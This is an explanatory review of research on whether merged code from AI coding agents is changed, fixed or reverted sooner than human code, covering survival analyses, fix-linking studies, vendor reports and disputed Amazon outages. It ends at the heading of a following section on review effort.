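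To learn whether AI code in particular needs rewriting sooner, researchers have to track individual lines whose origin is known. Rahman and colleagues did this in response to GitClear's churn figures.

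## Is code from AI agents changed sooner than human code in the same projects?

*Will It Survive?* found no sign that code from AI agents is changed sooner than human code in the same projects. Rahman and colleagues were testing what they call the disposable code hypothesis, that agents write throwaway code which later commits soon change. They used 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects. In some analyses agent code lasted longer than human code, but that result depends on how they weighted the lines. Because other researchers have reached different answers, Rahman and colleagues published a follow-up in November 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, which examines how much the answer depends on the method.

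### Following a line from merge to first change

Both papers use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. A line of code's survival time starts when a project merges the pull request that added it and ends when a later commit on the main branch changes or deletes it. Lines still unchanged when the study ends count as censored, which means their full survival time is unknown but lasts at least until that date. The pull requests in *Will It Survive?* date from before August 2025 and the study ended on 31 December 2025, so every line had at least five months in which to change.

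Censored lines are easy to mishandle. Suppose a project merges ten lines. Two change on day 10. Three are merged late and are still unchanged at 30 days old, when the study ends. Of the other five, one changes on day 40 and four never change during the study. Counting the three late lines as permanent survivors gives a survival rate of 7 in 10, or 70%, which is too high if any of them would have changed soon afterwards. Leaving them out gives 4 in 7, or 57%, which is too low because it ignores the 30 days they lasted.

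The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses each line for as long as anybody observed it. On day 10, 8 of the 10 lines survive. On day 40, 4 of the 5 lines still under observation survive. The estimate multiplies the two shares:

8/10 × 4/5 = 64%

If d lines change on a day when n unchanged lines are still under observation, the estimated share of unchanged lines is multiplied by 1 − d/n. Plotting this estimate against time gives a Kaplan-Meier curve. In the follow-up paper, 90.4% of human lines were still unchanged 30 days after the merge, compared with 88.8% for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together and 88.2% for Devin. The curves crossed after 45 to 60 days, and for most of the following months a larger share of agent lines than human lines remained unchanged.

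### Comparing agent and human lines

A Cox regression reduces the gap between two survival curves to a single hazard ratio, where a value below 1 means that agent lines change later than human lines. Rahman and colleagues used this model in *Will It Survive?*:

h(t) = h_r(t) × exp(β₁ × agent + β₂ × log(1 + lines added) + β₃ × log(1 + files changed))

Here h(t) is the rate at which lines still unchanged at age t are changed, and h_r(t) is the baseline rate in repository r. The variable "agent" is 1 for agent lines and 0 for human lines, so the hazard ratio is exp(β₁). The other two terms adjust for the size of the pull request. Because each repository has its own baseline, the model compares a line only with lines of the same age in the same repository.

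The paper gives each ratio with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

### The main result and how it depends on weighting

The 215 projects came from 816 AIDev repositories that had both agent and human pull requests. The researchers dropped projects that had no licence, no releases or only one contributor, along with the smallest and least active ones in each language. They also left out third-party code and build output stored in the repositories, since regenerating such a file changes all its lines at once.

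They split the agents into two groups. Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code count as supervised, because a developer typically starts each task and reviews the result. Devin, whose maker sells it as an autonomous software engineer, is the only agent in the second group. They based the split on how companies offered the tools in 2025, and nobody recorded how closely people supervised each pull request.

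| Hazard ratio against human code (95% interval) | Every pull request counts equally | Every line counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Supervised agents | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

With pull requests weighted equally, an agent line was about 17% less likely to change at any moment than a human line in the same repository. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. The gap came from Copilot and Codex, whose lines changed at 0.75 and 0.69 times the rate of human lines. These two tools opened 980 of the 1,055 supervised pull requests. The ratios for Cursor and Claude Code were well above 1, but those tools opened only 44 and 31 pull requests, and the intervals around their ratios were very wide.

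None of the differences is statistically significant when every line counts equally. Rahman and colleagues illustrate why weighting matters with an invented repository of 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add 10 lines that nobody ever touches. Weighting every line equally makes 91% of the code look short-lived (10,000 of 10,990 lines), while weighting every pull request equally makes only 1% look short-lived.

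They preferred to weight pull requests equally because they wanted to describe a typical contribution. A manager who wants to know how much of a codebase will change might reasonably prefer to count lines. Neither method measures effort, since reformatting 10,000 lines may take a single command.

The difference also took months to appear. The hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first 14 days after the merge, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. Within the first two weeks, the window GitClear uses for churn, later commits changed 8.3% of supervised agents' lines, 9.6% of human lines and 12.0% of Devin's. Over the first 90 days, the average agent line stayed unchanged only 0.8 days longer than the average human line, well within the margin of error.

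The evidence that agent code lasts longer is weaker than the 0.83 suggests. The typical supervised pull request was merged in mid-June 2025 and the typical human or Devin one in early April, so their code aged during different periods of the projects. Among pull requests merged from 16 May onwards, code from both supervised agents and Devin lasted longer than human code. But when the researchers compared supervised and human code from the same repository and month, the ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. That estimate is imprecise because few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month. Supervised code also had more of its lines in test files (35.6%, against 24.1% for human code), and lines in test files tend to change later. Adjusting for the history and type of each file moved the overall ratio from 0.83 to 0.88.

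The finding that agent code did not change sooner is firmer, since none of the paper's comparisons of agents as a whole pointed to earlier changes. The nearest exception is Devin, whose code changed sooner than human code in an unweighted comparison of blocks of consecutive lines rather than single lines (1.24, just reaching significance).

### Nine choices that can move the answer

In the follow-up, Rahman and colleagues list nine choices that any study of merged code has to make:

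- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to include
- what to count (lines, blocks or pull requests) and how much weight each gets
- which edits count as a change
- how to work out why somebody made the change
- whether to compare code across all projects or only within each one
- how to compute the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who made the change

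They then reanalysed the same pull requests while varying these choices.

It is hard to track whether a line of code has changed. A crude method checks whether each line number still holds the same text. If somebody adds one line at the top of a file, everything below it moves down and looks changed. In a hand check of 299 lines, weighted to represent the larger sample, only 35.9% of the changes this method reported were real. A tracker that follows each line through moves and renames was right 98.7% of the time. On the same sample of code, the crude method counted 64.5% of human-written lines as changed, while the better tracker counted 29.0%.

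Including third-party and generated files distorts the comparison even more. Human pull requests contained 96% of the 205,180 lines in these files, most of them in one bundled file. With these lines included, later commits appeared to change 46.5% of human lines, and agent code looked less than half as likely to change as human code. Excluding them lowered the human figure to 25.0% and nearly closed the gap.

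The table below shows how the estimates depend on what is counted. All the comparisons use the better tracker and pool code from all 215 repositories.

| What the comparison counts | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Each line once | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request once | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive lines once | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Each line once, with at most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file | 0.67 | 1.29 |
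| Each line once, including third-party and generated files | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Each line once, without Devin's largest pull request | 0.89 | 1.42 |
| Each line once, only pull requests with eight months of follow-up | too few | 1.70 |

The supervised agents' ratios stay below 1 throughout, while Devin's ranges from 0.39 to 1.70. A single pull request explains much of that variation. In pdfme, an open-source PDF library, Devin added 36,537 lines at once, which is 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the study. Later commits changed only 4.8% of them, compared with 37.5% of Devin's lines outside its five largest pull requests. Devin's work therefore looks durable when every line counts equally, because the pdfme code dominates, but that code is only one of 412 contributions when every pull request counts equally.

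Requiring eight months of follow-up has a similar effect, because it excludes 142 of Devin's pull requests, including the pdfme one. When the researchers dropped those 142 but followed the rest for only five months, they got almost the same ratio (1.72), so the estimate changed because of the exclusions rather than the extra months.

The choice of which edits to count made less difference. Edits that don't change the code's structure, such as renaming or restyling, made up 14.2% of the changes to Devin's code that the researchers could classify, compared with 7.0% for supervised agents' code and 5.8% for human code. Excluding these edits never reversed the direction of a significant result, but it could affect whether a difference was significant. Within the same repositories, the ratio for supervised agents' code was 0.81 (not significant) when all edits counted and 0.72 (significant) when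 only structural edits did.

Sorting changes by their reason is error-prone. Many studies use keyword rules, which look for words such as "fix" in the commit message. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found that a rule searching for "auth", as a sign of security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that credits an agent. As a result, the rules classified 29.7% of the commits that changed agent code as preventive maintenance. The figure fell to 3.9% when the rules matched only whole words.

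For the follow-up, one of the researchers labelled 618 commits by hand. Agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.38 for keyword rules and 0.69 to 0.71 for three language models. Two people labelling the same commits agreed at 0.68, so the models did about as well as a second person could. Classifying all 5,303 commits with the three models cost about $47. People appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code only when the keyword rules were used to classify the commits.

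### Why the verdict on Devin depends on the uncertainty

The lingo.dev commit that restyled 128 Devin lines shows the statistical problem. A method that treats those lines as independent counts them as 128 pieces of evidence that Devin's code changes early, even though they all changed because one person decided to tidy up a file.

Whether lines are treated as independent matters a great deal with 644,177 lines, the number left in the follow-up after further cleaning. When every line counts once, Devin's ratio across all repositories is 0.896. If the lines are independent, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is 0.008 and the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.91, entirely below the human rate. Lines in the same repository tend to change together, however, and treating each repository as a cluster raises the standard error to 0.38 and widens the interval to between 0.43 and 1.89. That is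 compatible with Devin's code changing at less than half the human rate or nearly twice as fast.

Rahman and colleagues fitted 88 specifications, each a complete set of analysis choices, with 44 for the supervised agents and 44 for Devin. In each group, 22 compared code across all repositories and 22 compared it only within repositories. When the researchers treated lines as independent, 15 of the 22 specifications that compared Devin across repositories showed its code changing sooner than human code. That number fell to 9 when they clustered by pull request and to 3 when they clustered by repository.

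To test whether 3 such verdicts could be luck, they shuffled the labels marking pull requests as Devin's or human 500 times and refitted all the models each time. The shuffled data, which contain no real Devin effect, produced at least 3 such verdicts about 35% of the time. In comparisons within repositories, no specification showed any difference for Devin once they clustered by repository.

That is still not evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories had both kinds, so the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third, or more than three times, the human rate. Adding newer data would not help much. From January to June 2026, Devin opened 780 pull requests in only 6 of the 215 repositories, and 724 of them went to a single project.

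The result for supervised agents held up better. With clustering by repository, their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of the 44 specifications, showed no significant difference in 19, and was changed significantly sooner in 1. That exception combined blocks of lines with the crude line-number tracker. Of the 44 estimates, 42 were below 1, meaning that agent code lasted longer, and shuffled labels rarely produced as many significant results in that direction. Hidden AI code in the human group probably doesn't explain this, because the approximate ratio stayed between 0.78 and 0.87 after allowing for the estimated amount of such code.

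Copilot accounts for most of the effect, however. When the researchers compared each agent with people in the same repositories, counting every line once, only Copilot's interval excluded 1 (0.65, from 0.46 to 0.95). The data contain 489 Copilot pull requests, nearly all from May to July 2025. The evidence therefore best supports a narrow claim, that merged Copilot code from mid-2025 was changed later than human code in the same open-source projects. Maintainers reject agent pull requests more often than human ones, so merged agent code has passed a stricter filter.

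### Why other studies disagree

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that human code lasts longer than code from Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's agent Jules. They checked whether the lines added in the first commit of each pull request were still unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later. Human commits kept all their lines slightly more often than commits from any of the five agents.

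A measure that counts a commit as surviving only if none of its lines change makes large commits look less durable. If each line has a 1% chance of changing, a 10-line commit stays intact about 90% of the time and a 100-line commit only about 37% of the time. If agents' commits were larger, they would look worse on this measure even if their lines were no more likely to change.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison as closely as their data allowed, measuring lines because they couldn't identify each pull request's first commit. After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged, compared with 96.1% for Copilot, 93.2% for Codex, 88.6% for Devin and 81.8% for Claude Code. This matches the earlier finding for Devin and Claude Code but not for Copilot or Codex. When they compared each agent with people in the same repositories, only Copilot's code differed from human code, and it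 lasted longer.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached a more favourable verdict on agents with another measure. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days, counted the later commits that touched the most-changed file in each one, and divided by the number of lines the pull request had changed:

churn = 100 × follow-up commits ÷ changed lines

None of the five agents had more churn than people working in the same repositories. Claude Code had by far the least, with a median of 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people.

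This measure gives large pull requests lower churn because it divides follow-up commits by size. The median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. Three follow-up commits to each would give a churn of 0.6 per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.8 for people, close to the medians Kraishan reports. Before dividing by size, the gap in follow-up commits between Claude Code and people was negligible. The measure also counts every commit to the file, even if the commit doesn't touch the agent's lines. In the re-run, Copilot again had less churn than people, but Claude Code no longer stood out, and no agent differed significantly from people once the model accounted for the repository.

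Kraishan also searched for reverts in the same 90 days and found them for 6.1% of merged Codex pull requests, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's. The search relied on the wording of commit messages for the most-changed file, so some of these reverts may have undone someone else's change to that file. It would also miss cases where a maintainer rewrote the code without saying so in the commit message.

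*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports the sharpest contrast. It tracked functions and other named pieces of code in AIDev and found that those added by agents were removed after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people. Churn was 7.33% for agents and 4.10% for people. With churn that low, the medians presumably cover only the pieces that were removed and omit the large majority that survived, which is the error that censoring is meant to prevent. The churn figures suggest that agent code is less durable, but they compare agent pull requests from all 2,807 repositories in AIDev's curated subset with human ones from only 818, so differences between projects could account for some or all of the gap.

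Studies that compare lines within the same project mostly find no significant overall difference in how long AI-agent and human code survives. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found the same in 182 repositories, using data up to May 2026.

### A checklist for future studies

Rahman and colleagues turned their results into ten recommendations.

| Choice | Recommendation |
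|---|---|
| Tracking | Follow each line through moves and renames, confirm each change in the commit itself, and repeat the analysis with a second tracker |
| Files and weights | Remove third-party and generated files, keep every line of large pull requests, and report results both per line and per pull request |
| Meaning of a change | Report content edits, deletions and spacing changes separately, and repeat the analysis with structural edits only |
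| Reasons for changes | Prefer language models to keyword rules, and check them against commits that people have labelled |
| Comparison | Compare code within repositories, and state how many repositories contribute and how large a difference the study could detect |
| Uncertainty | Cluster by repository and test the results against shuffled labels |
| Follow-up period | State which pull requests the period excludes, and repeat the analysis with a longer one |
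| Who made the change | State the unit, the period and the rule for identifying people and agents |
| Change over time | Check whether the hazard ratio stays constant, and report separate periods if it doesn't |
| Reporting | Publish the results for many combinations of choices |

In the first week after the merge, Devin's code appeared to change 1.72 times as fast as human code in the same repositories (p = 0.007). But the researchers had picked that week after seeing that the curves looked different there. For a fairer test, they chose the period using half the repositories and checked it on the other half. They did this five times, and the effect never reappeared. It may still be real, but these data can't establish it.

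Few companies could follow the whole checklist, and a single company's figures may be weak evidence about AI code in general. In the repository wandb/weave, later commits changed 17.2% of 332 supervised agent lines and 93.2% of 296 human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, they changed 73.3% of 30 agent lines and 1.3% of 1,068 human lines. With samples this small, a few commits can determine the result. A manager comparing AI and human code should at least check how much of each total comes from one large change.

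### Why unchanged code may not be good code

A line may go unchanged for a long time because it is good, but also because the program never runs it, because it contains a fault that nobody has found yet, or because people don't understand it and avoid touching it. The last is a plausible worry for code that no person wrote. Survival analysis counts all of these lines as successes. It would also have counted the faulty librealsense line as a survivor, since the repair didn't change that line.

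An early change is not always a bad sign. For both human and Devin code, more than a quarter of the recorded changes deleted whole files, which may only mean that a project dropped a feature or replaced a module.

*Will It Survive?* suggests that the file an agent edits matters more than the code it writes. Rahman and colleagues trained models to predict which files touched by agents would change again. Models that used the words in the code scored about 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that used only the file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months scored 0.78. Predicting which lines would change worked barely better than chance, and ranking lines by length did just as well. A team could therefore lengthen the average life of its AI code by assigning agents to files that rarely change, without improving the code.

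The researchers checked whether agent code lasted only because its faults took longer to surface. If so, repairs should make up a larger share of its eventual changes than of changes to human code. The shares were close: using keyword rules, the researchers classified 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code as repairs, against 32.5% for human code. The follow-up's corrected estimate was about one in four for both. But the data end in December 2025, five to twelve months after the merges, so they don't cover faults that take years to appear.

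## Does merged AI code need more bug fixes and reverts?

Merged code from coding agents probably needs bug fixes somewhat more often than human code in the same projects. The two main studies both suggest this, but the absolute differences are small and neither result is conclusive. Reverts barely rise with AI use. Companies' own figures show much larger increases in bugs and outages, but those increases are harder to trace to AI code.

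### Linking a fix to the change it repairs

Git doesn't record which earlier change a bug fix repairs, so researchers have to work it out. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did this for the projects in AIDev with at least 500 stars. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one that met four conditions:

- It joined the same project within the next 30 days.
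- AIDev classifies its task as a fix.
- It changed at least one file that the first pull request had changed.
- At least one of the shared files was more than boilerplate. Nearly every pull request touches files such as changelogs, so sharing one means little.

They called any match a candidate fix. A match can easily be a coincidence, because two pull requests may change the same frequently edited file for unrelated reasons. Two of the researchers therefore read 50 pairs, including the descriptions, commit messages and edits to the shared files, and decided whether the second pull request repaired something the first had introduced. They agreed on 45 pairs and used those to develop an automated judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which then classified the other 4,716 pairs.

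To check the model, one researcher labelled 100 more pairs, half following agent merges and half following human merges. The model had classified 60 of the pairs as direct fixes, and the researcher agreed on 54 of them, 27 of 30 in each group. The model therefore doesn't seem to be biased against agents.

Of 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, matched by shared files and a "fix" label. Reading the pairs confirmed a fix for only 4.5% of the merges, or about 4.1% after allowing for the model's errors. Relying on shared files and labels alone would have given a rate about five times as high as the verified 4.5%.

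### The gap between agent and human merges

For the comparison with people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cut off both groups on 28 June 2025, when the human data end.

| | Agent merges | Human merges |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| With a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| With a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

That is about 37 verified fixes per 1,000 agent merges and 23 per 1,000 human merges. Totals like these can mislead if agents work mostly in projects with high fix rates. Suppose one project fixes 10% of everything it merges and another fixes 1%. If agents do most of the merging in the first and people do most of it in the second, agents will look worse overall even though they are no worse in either project.

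The researchers dealt with this by using the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which makes the comparison inside each project and then combines the results:

OR = Σ(aᵢdᵢ / nᵢ) ÷ Σ(bᵢcᵢ / nᵢ)

In project i, aᵢ agent merges needed a fix and bᵢ didn't, cᵢ human merges needed a fix and dᵢ didn't, and nᵢ is the total number of merges. Projects with merges from only one group, or with no fixes, add nothing to either sum. Across the 218 projects with merges from both groups, the odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes are rare, this means an agent merge was about 1.6 times as likely to need one. The gap appeared on the first day after the merge, and half of the fixes in each group came within a week.

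The interval is wide because only 169 merges in the comparison had a verified fix, 74 by agents and 95 by people. The method also misses some repairs, such as those made in a different file, after more than 30 days, or in a pull request that AIDev doesn't label as a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that they applied the same rules to both groups, so these omissions should affect the comparison less than the rates.

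The study may also have missed more fixes to human code than to agent code, because it searched for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev. The dataset has 6,618 human pull requests from 818 popular projects, or about eight per project over six months, so it is probably a sample and not a full record. People opened 89% of the fixes that the study found for human merges but only 27% of those for agent merges, so any missing human pull requests would hide more of the repairs to human code. If the dataset contained only half of the fixes that people made, the true rates would be roughly 4.7% for agent merges and 4.4% for human ones, and the gap would nearly disappear. Nobody has reported how complete the human data is for these projects, so the 1.62 may be too high.

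### Bug fixes counted line by line

Using newer data, from May 2025 to May 2026, Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 projects and classified the commit that first changed or deleted it. Overall, lines written by agents were about as likely to be changed or deleted as lines written by humans (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but for different reasons.

Xia and Miller found that bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines by 180 days after the merge. Agent lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance (interval 2% to 108%). This estimate comes from a competing-risks model, which allows for other kinds of change, because a line already replaced by a new feature can no longer receive a bug fix. A more standard model, run only on corrective changes, gave a similar increase of 49%.

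Fewer changes of other kinds partly offset the extra fixes to agent code. People and agents were less likely to change agent lines while restyling code, preparing a release or adjusting build settings. Two kinds of code can therefore last equally long even if one needs more repairs, so the survival results can't show whether agent code has more bugs.

The evidence for the 46% is fairly weak, since the interval only just excludes no difference. Xia and Miller also fitted a model for each of five broad reasons and 13 narrower ones, and with that many comparisons, about one would look significant by chance alone. But corrective maintenance was natural to test, and the result agrees with that of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who used a different dataset and counted fixes differently.

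In their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on the AIDev code and also found no significant overall difference between agent and human lines in the same projects. The result for corrective maintenance depended on how they classified the reason for each commit. One method gave a hazard ratio of 0.68, which would mean agent code needed less fixing, and another gave 1.37, which would mean it needed more. Neither ratio was significantly different from 1.

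Xia and Miller's own classifier first sorts commits by the file types they touch, standard prefixes in their messages and keywords, then passes unclear cases to a language model. One of them labelled 100 commits by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the classifier (Cohen's kappa of 0.94). Two people labelling the commits in the AIDev study reached a kappa of only 0.68, so a second labeller would have made the check more convincing.

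The re-run doesn't refute the original finding, because it covers older code, mostly by Copilot and Devin, and its estimate of 1.37 is not far from Xia and Miller's. But it means that a significant result from one classifier isn't enough. Rahman and colleagues re-ran five published designs, including the fix-linking one, and each result changed when they altered a single choice.

Xia and Miller also looked at whole projects month by month. When the agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. In a project where 25% of commits are corrective, that would raise the share to about 26.5%. For commits made by people, the odds were 8.6% higher. The analysis can't rule out that both figures rose for some other reason, such as a project growing quickly, and counting corrective commits doesn't measure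 how long each fix took.

### Merging without review

How agent code compared with human code varied widely across projects. Xia and Miller tested six project characteristics that might explain the variation, and only the share of pull requests merged without review had a significant association. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the hazard ratio for agent code against human code was about 6% higher.

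That analysis measured the rate of all changes to agent lines, not just bug fixes. The interval again only just excluded no effect, and all six characteristics together explained 6% of the variation between projects. In Xia and Miller's estimates, agent code changed relatively sooner in projects that devoted more of their changes to test files. This is the opposite of what they expected, and it runs against their suggestion that weak testing was also linked to earlier changes. That estimate was not significant either.

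Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar link in their pooled data, where agent pull requests that later needed a fix had slightly shorter reviews with fewer comments. Within a single project, the pattern reversed. With the number of files held constant, an agent pull request with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. This is probably because difficult changes take more rounds of work, attract more comments and still contain more faults. A tenfold difference is also large when the typical agent pull request has only a few commits. These figures might help a team decide which merges to watch, but they don't show whether more review prevents faults.

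### How often teams undo AI changes

Reverts are simpler to count than fixes because the commit is usually labeled as a revert. Xia and Miller estimated that AI code was reverted at 1.42 times the human rate, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 3.54, which is too wide to show whether the AI rate is higher or lower. At Google, Tran and colleagues found a lower revert rate for AI code.

The largest dataset comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' output and AI adoption. Its *AI Engineering Trends* groups companies by the share of engineers who use AI tools at least three days a week, and compares the percentage of pull requests later reverted in the higher-adoption groups with the percentage in the lowest one. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

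| Edition (2026) | Pull requests | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points | Implied rate in the lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 20 million | 7 to 11% | 0.04 to 0.07 | about 0.6% |
| March | 37 million | 5 to 11% | 0.03 to 0.07 | about 0.6% |
| July | 90 million | 4 to 8% | 0.02 to 0.04 | about 0.5% |

At the July rates, a low-adoption company would revert about 50 of every 10,000 pull requests and a high-adoption company 52 to 54. In its July edition, Jellyfish says the recent relative rise came from a falling rate in the low-adoption group, with no increase in the others. Jellyfish also called the increase slight in its March edition.

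The total number of reverts can rise much more than the revert rate. In the July data, engineers at the companies with the highest adoption merged 67% more pull requests than those at companies with the lowest. If their revert rate was also 4 to 8% higher, each engineer's work led to roughly 75% more reverts. A team would notice that increase even though the average pull request was hardly riskier. These figures compare different companies, and the August edition of the Jellyfish report describes its comparisons as correlational.

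Jellyfish's rates are far below the 6.1 to 14.5% that Kraishan found in open-source projects. Kraishan's search of commit messages could pick up reverts of other people's work, whereas Jellyfish counts the pull requests that a team rolled back. This difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap, though company teams may also revert less often than open-source projects.

A low revert rate is weak evidence of good code because teams often "fix forward", repairing a fault with a new change and keeping the rest of the work. This is common when other code already depends on the faulty change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes after 4.5% of the agent merges they studied, about nine times the share of pull requests reverted at the low-adoption companies in Jellyfish's data. The two figures come from very different projects, but the gap suggests that revert counts miss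 most repairs.

In a joint analysis with OpenAI, which sells the coding agent Codex, Jellyfish found that 9.5% of pull requests were for bug tickets at the highest levels of AI adoption, compared with 7.5% at the baseline. Reverts showed no comparable increase. Jellyfish says the extra bug work could mean that AI code has more faults or that AI tools help teams clear old bugs faster. Its earlier analysis, *AI Use in Engineering Up 260% YoY*, found that the bug share was 8 to 9% at every level of AI adoption.

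Counts of reverts and fixes miss faults that nobody has noticed. The broken script in librealsense stopped with an error, but a wrong discount or a rarely used security check can stay wrong for years without being fixed or reverted. A revert can also undo code that works, for instance when a company postpones a feature.

### Bugs and incidents across companies

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash*, which also reported the 861% rise in churn, found much larger effects. Teams had 54% more bugs per developer, 28.7% more bugs per pull request and 57.9% more incidents per month in their quarters of highest AI use than in their quarters of lowest use. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Tickets reopened after being marked as finished, which are close to the definition of rework, rose by 12.6%.

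The bug figures are consistent with each other. If developers merged 16.2% more pull requests, as Faros AI reports, and each had 28.7% more bugs, bugs per developer would rise by about 50%, close to the 54% it reports. But the average pull request also changed 51.3% more lines, so bugs per changed line would have fallen by about 15% on those averages. Faros AI says it hasn't yet checked whether the increases persist after allowing for size. Teams still have to deal with the extra bugs, but the figures don't show that AI code has more bugs per line.

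The incident figures don't fit together. Incidents per pull request were 3.4 times as high, while monthly incidents were 1.6 times as high. For both to be true of the same teams, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. Each developer merged more pull requests, so the teams would have had to lose about 60% of their developers. The two figures probably come from different sets of companies, or a few teams with very few pull requests raised the average number of incidents per pull request. The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents is the safer figure to use, and the claim that incidents have "tripled" is best ignored until Faros AI explains the difference.

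Faros AI sells the platform that collected the data and advises customers on controlling AI code, so it gains from alarming results. Quarters with high AI use also usually come later than quarters with low use, and other things may have changed at the company in between. Less than 1% of the pull requests in the data came from an agent working on its own, so the report mostly describes developers using AI tools rather than agent pull requests like those in the academic studies.

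DORA has asked about the same problem for longer, through an annual survey. According to a summary by the vendor Encore (2026), DORA estimated in 2024 that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with greater instability. The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents, according to *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025).

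By 2025, DORA measured instability with the two rates that Harvey defines, the share of deployments that fail and the share that are unplanned. RedMonk (2025) explains that teams normally make more unplanned deployments than failed ones, so the second rate gives DORA another way to detect trouble. Both rates come from survey answers, not deployment records.

The instability finding is more credible because it goes against the commercial interest of Google, which runs DORA and sells AI coding tools. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget it was no surprise that speed would improve before stability when a technology is new. But the survey can't show that AI caused the instability, because companies that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks with their releases.

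DORA's 2025 report concludes that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices should protect the team. Faros AI, however, found the same deterioration in organisations with strong practices, and argues that surveys like DORA's miss problems that respondents have not yet encountered. This is a fair criticism of surveys, but Faros AI's own figures have the problems described above.

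DORA's report on the financial return from AI tools (2026) lists unnecessary rework among the costs of instability. 7ynk3r's blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) says that the report's model raises the change failure rate from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. A team with 100 deployments a month would have six failures instead of five, or nine if it also deployed 50% more often. The post also cites increases of 242% in incidents per pull request and nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These figures match Faros AI's so closely that they are almost certainly the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

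Averages may also hide large differences between companies. DX, another engineering analytics vendor, reports that many organisations' change failure rates now move by as much as 3 percentage points in either direction, compared with an industry benchmark of 4%. DX says AI has increased this volatility but did not create it. A rise from 4% to 7% is a serious problem for a company, even if another company's improvement cancels it out in the average.

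If the number of code changes doubles and the failure rate per change stays the same, the people on call have twice as many failures to handle. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify responded to the growth in its code changes by reviewing its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back.

### Outages blamed on AI

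In March 2026, an outage on Amazon's shopping site left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment. The Financial Times then obtained an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

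Amazon disputes most of this, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval rule. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune reported that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. They may have deleted it because the diagnosis was hasty or because it was embarrassing.

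A similar dispute arose a few weeks earlier, when the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages in its cloud business. In a public rebuttal, Amazon said that the December 2025 interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a person for setting up access permissions wrongly and said the same mistake could happen with any tool. Amazon sells Kiro, the AI coding tool in question, so it has a reason to blame the permissions. But permissions that are too broad can turn a small mistake by a person or an AI tool into an outage, so both accounts could be partly right.

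These cases are poor evidence of how often AI code fails, because nobody has published the number of AI-assisted changes at Amazon that caused no trouble, or the outage rate for changes made without AI. The cases also show that AI-related failures are hard to define. In the wiki incident, a person acted on an AI tool's advice, and no AI-written code was involved. A study that classifies failures by who wrote the code would attribute that outage to humans.

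## Does AI code take more work to review?

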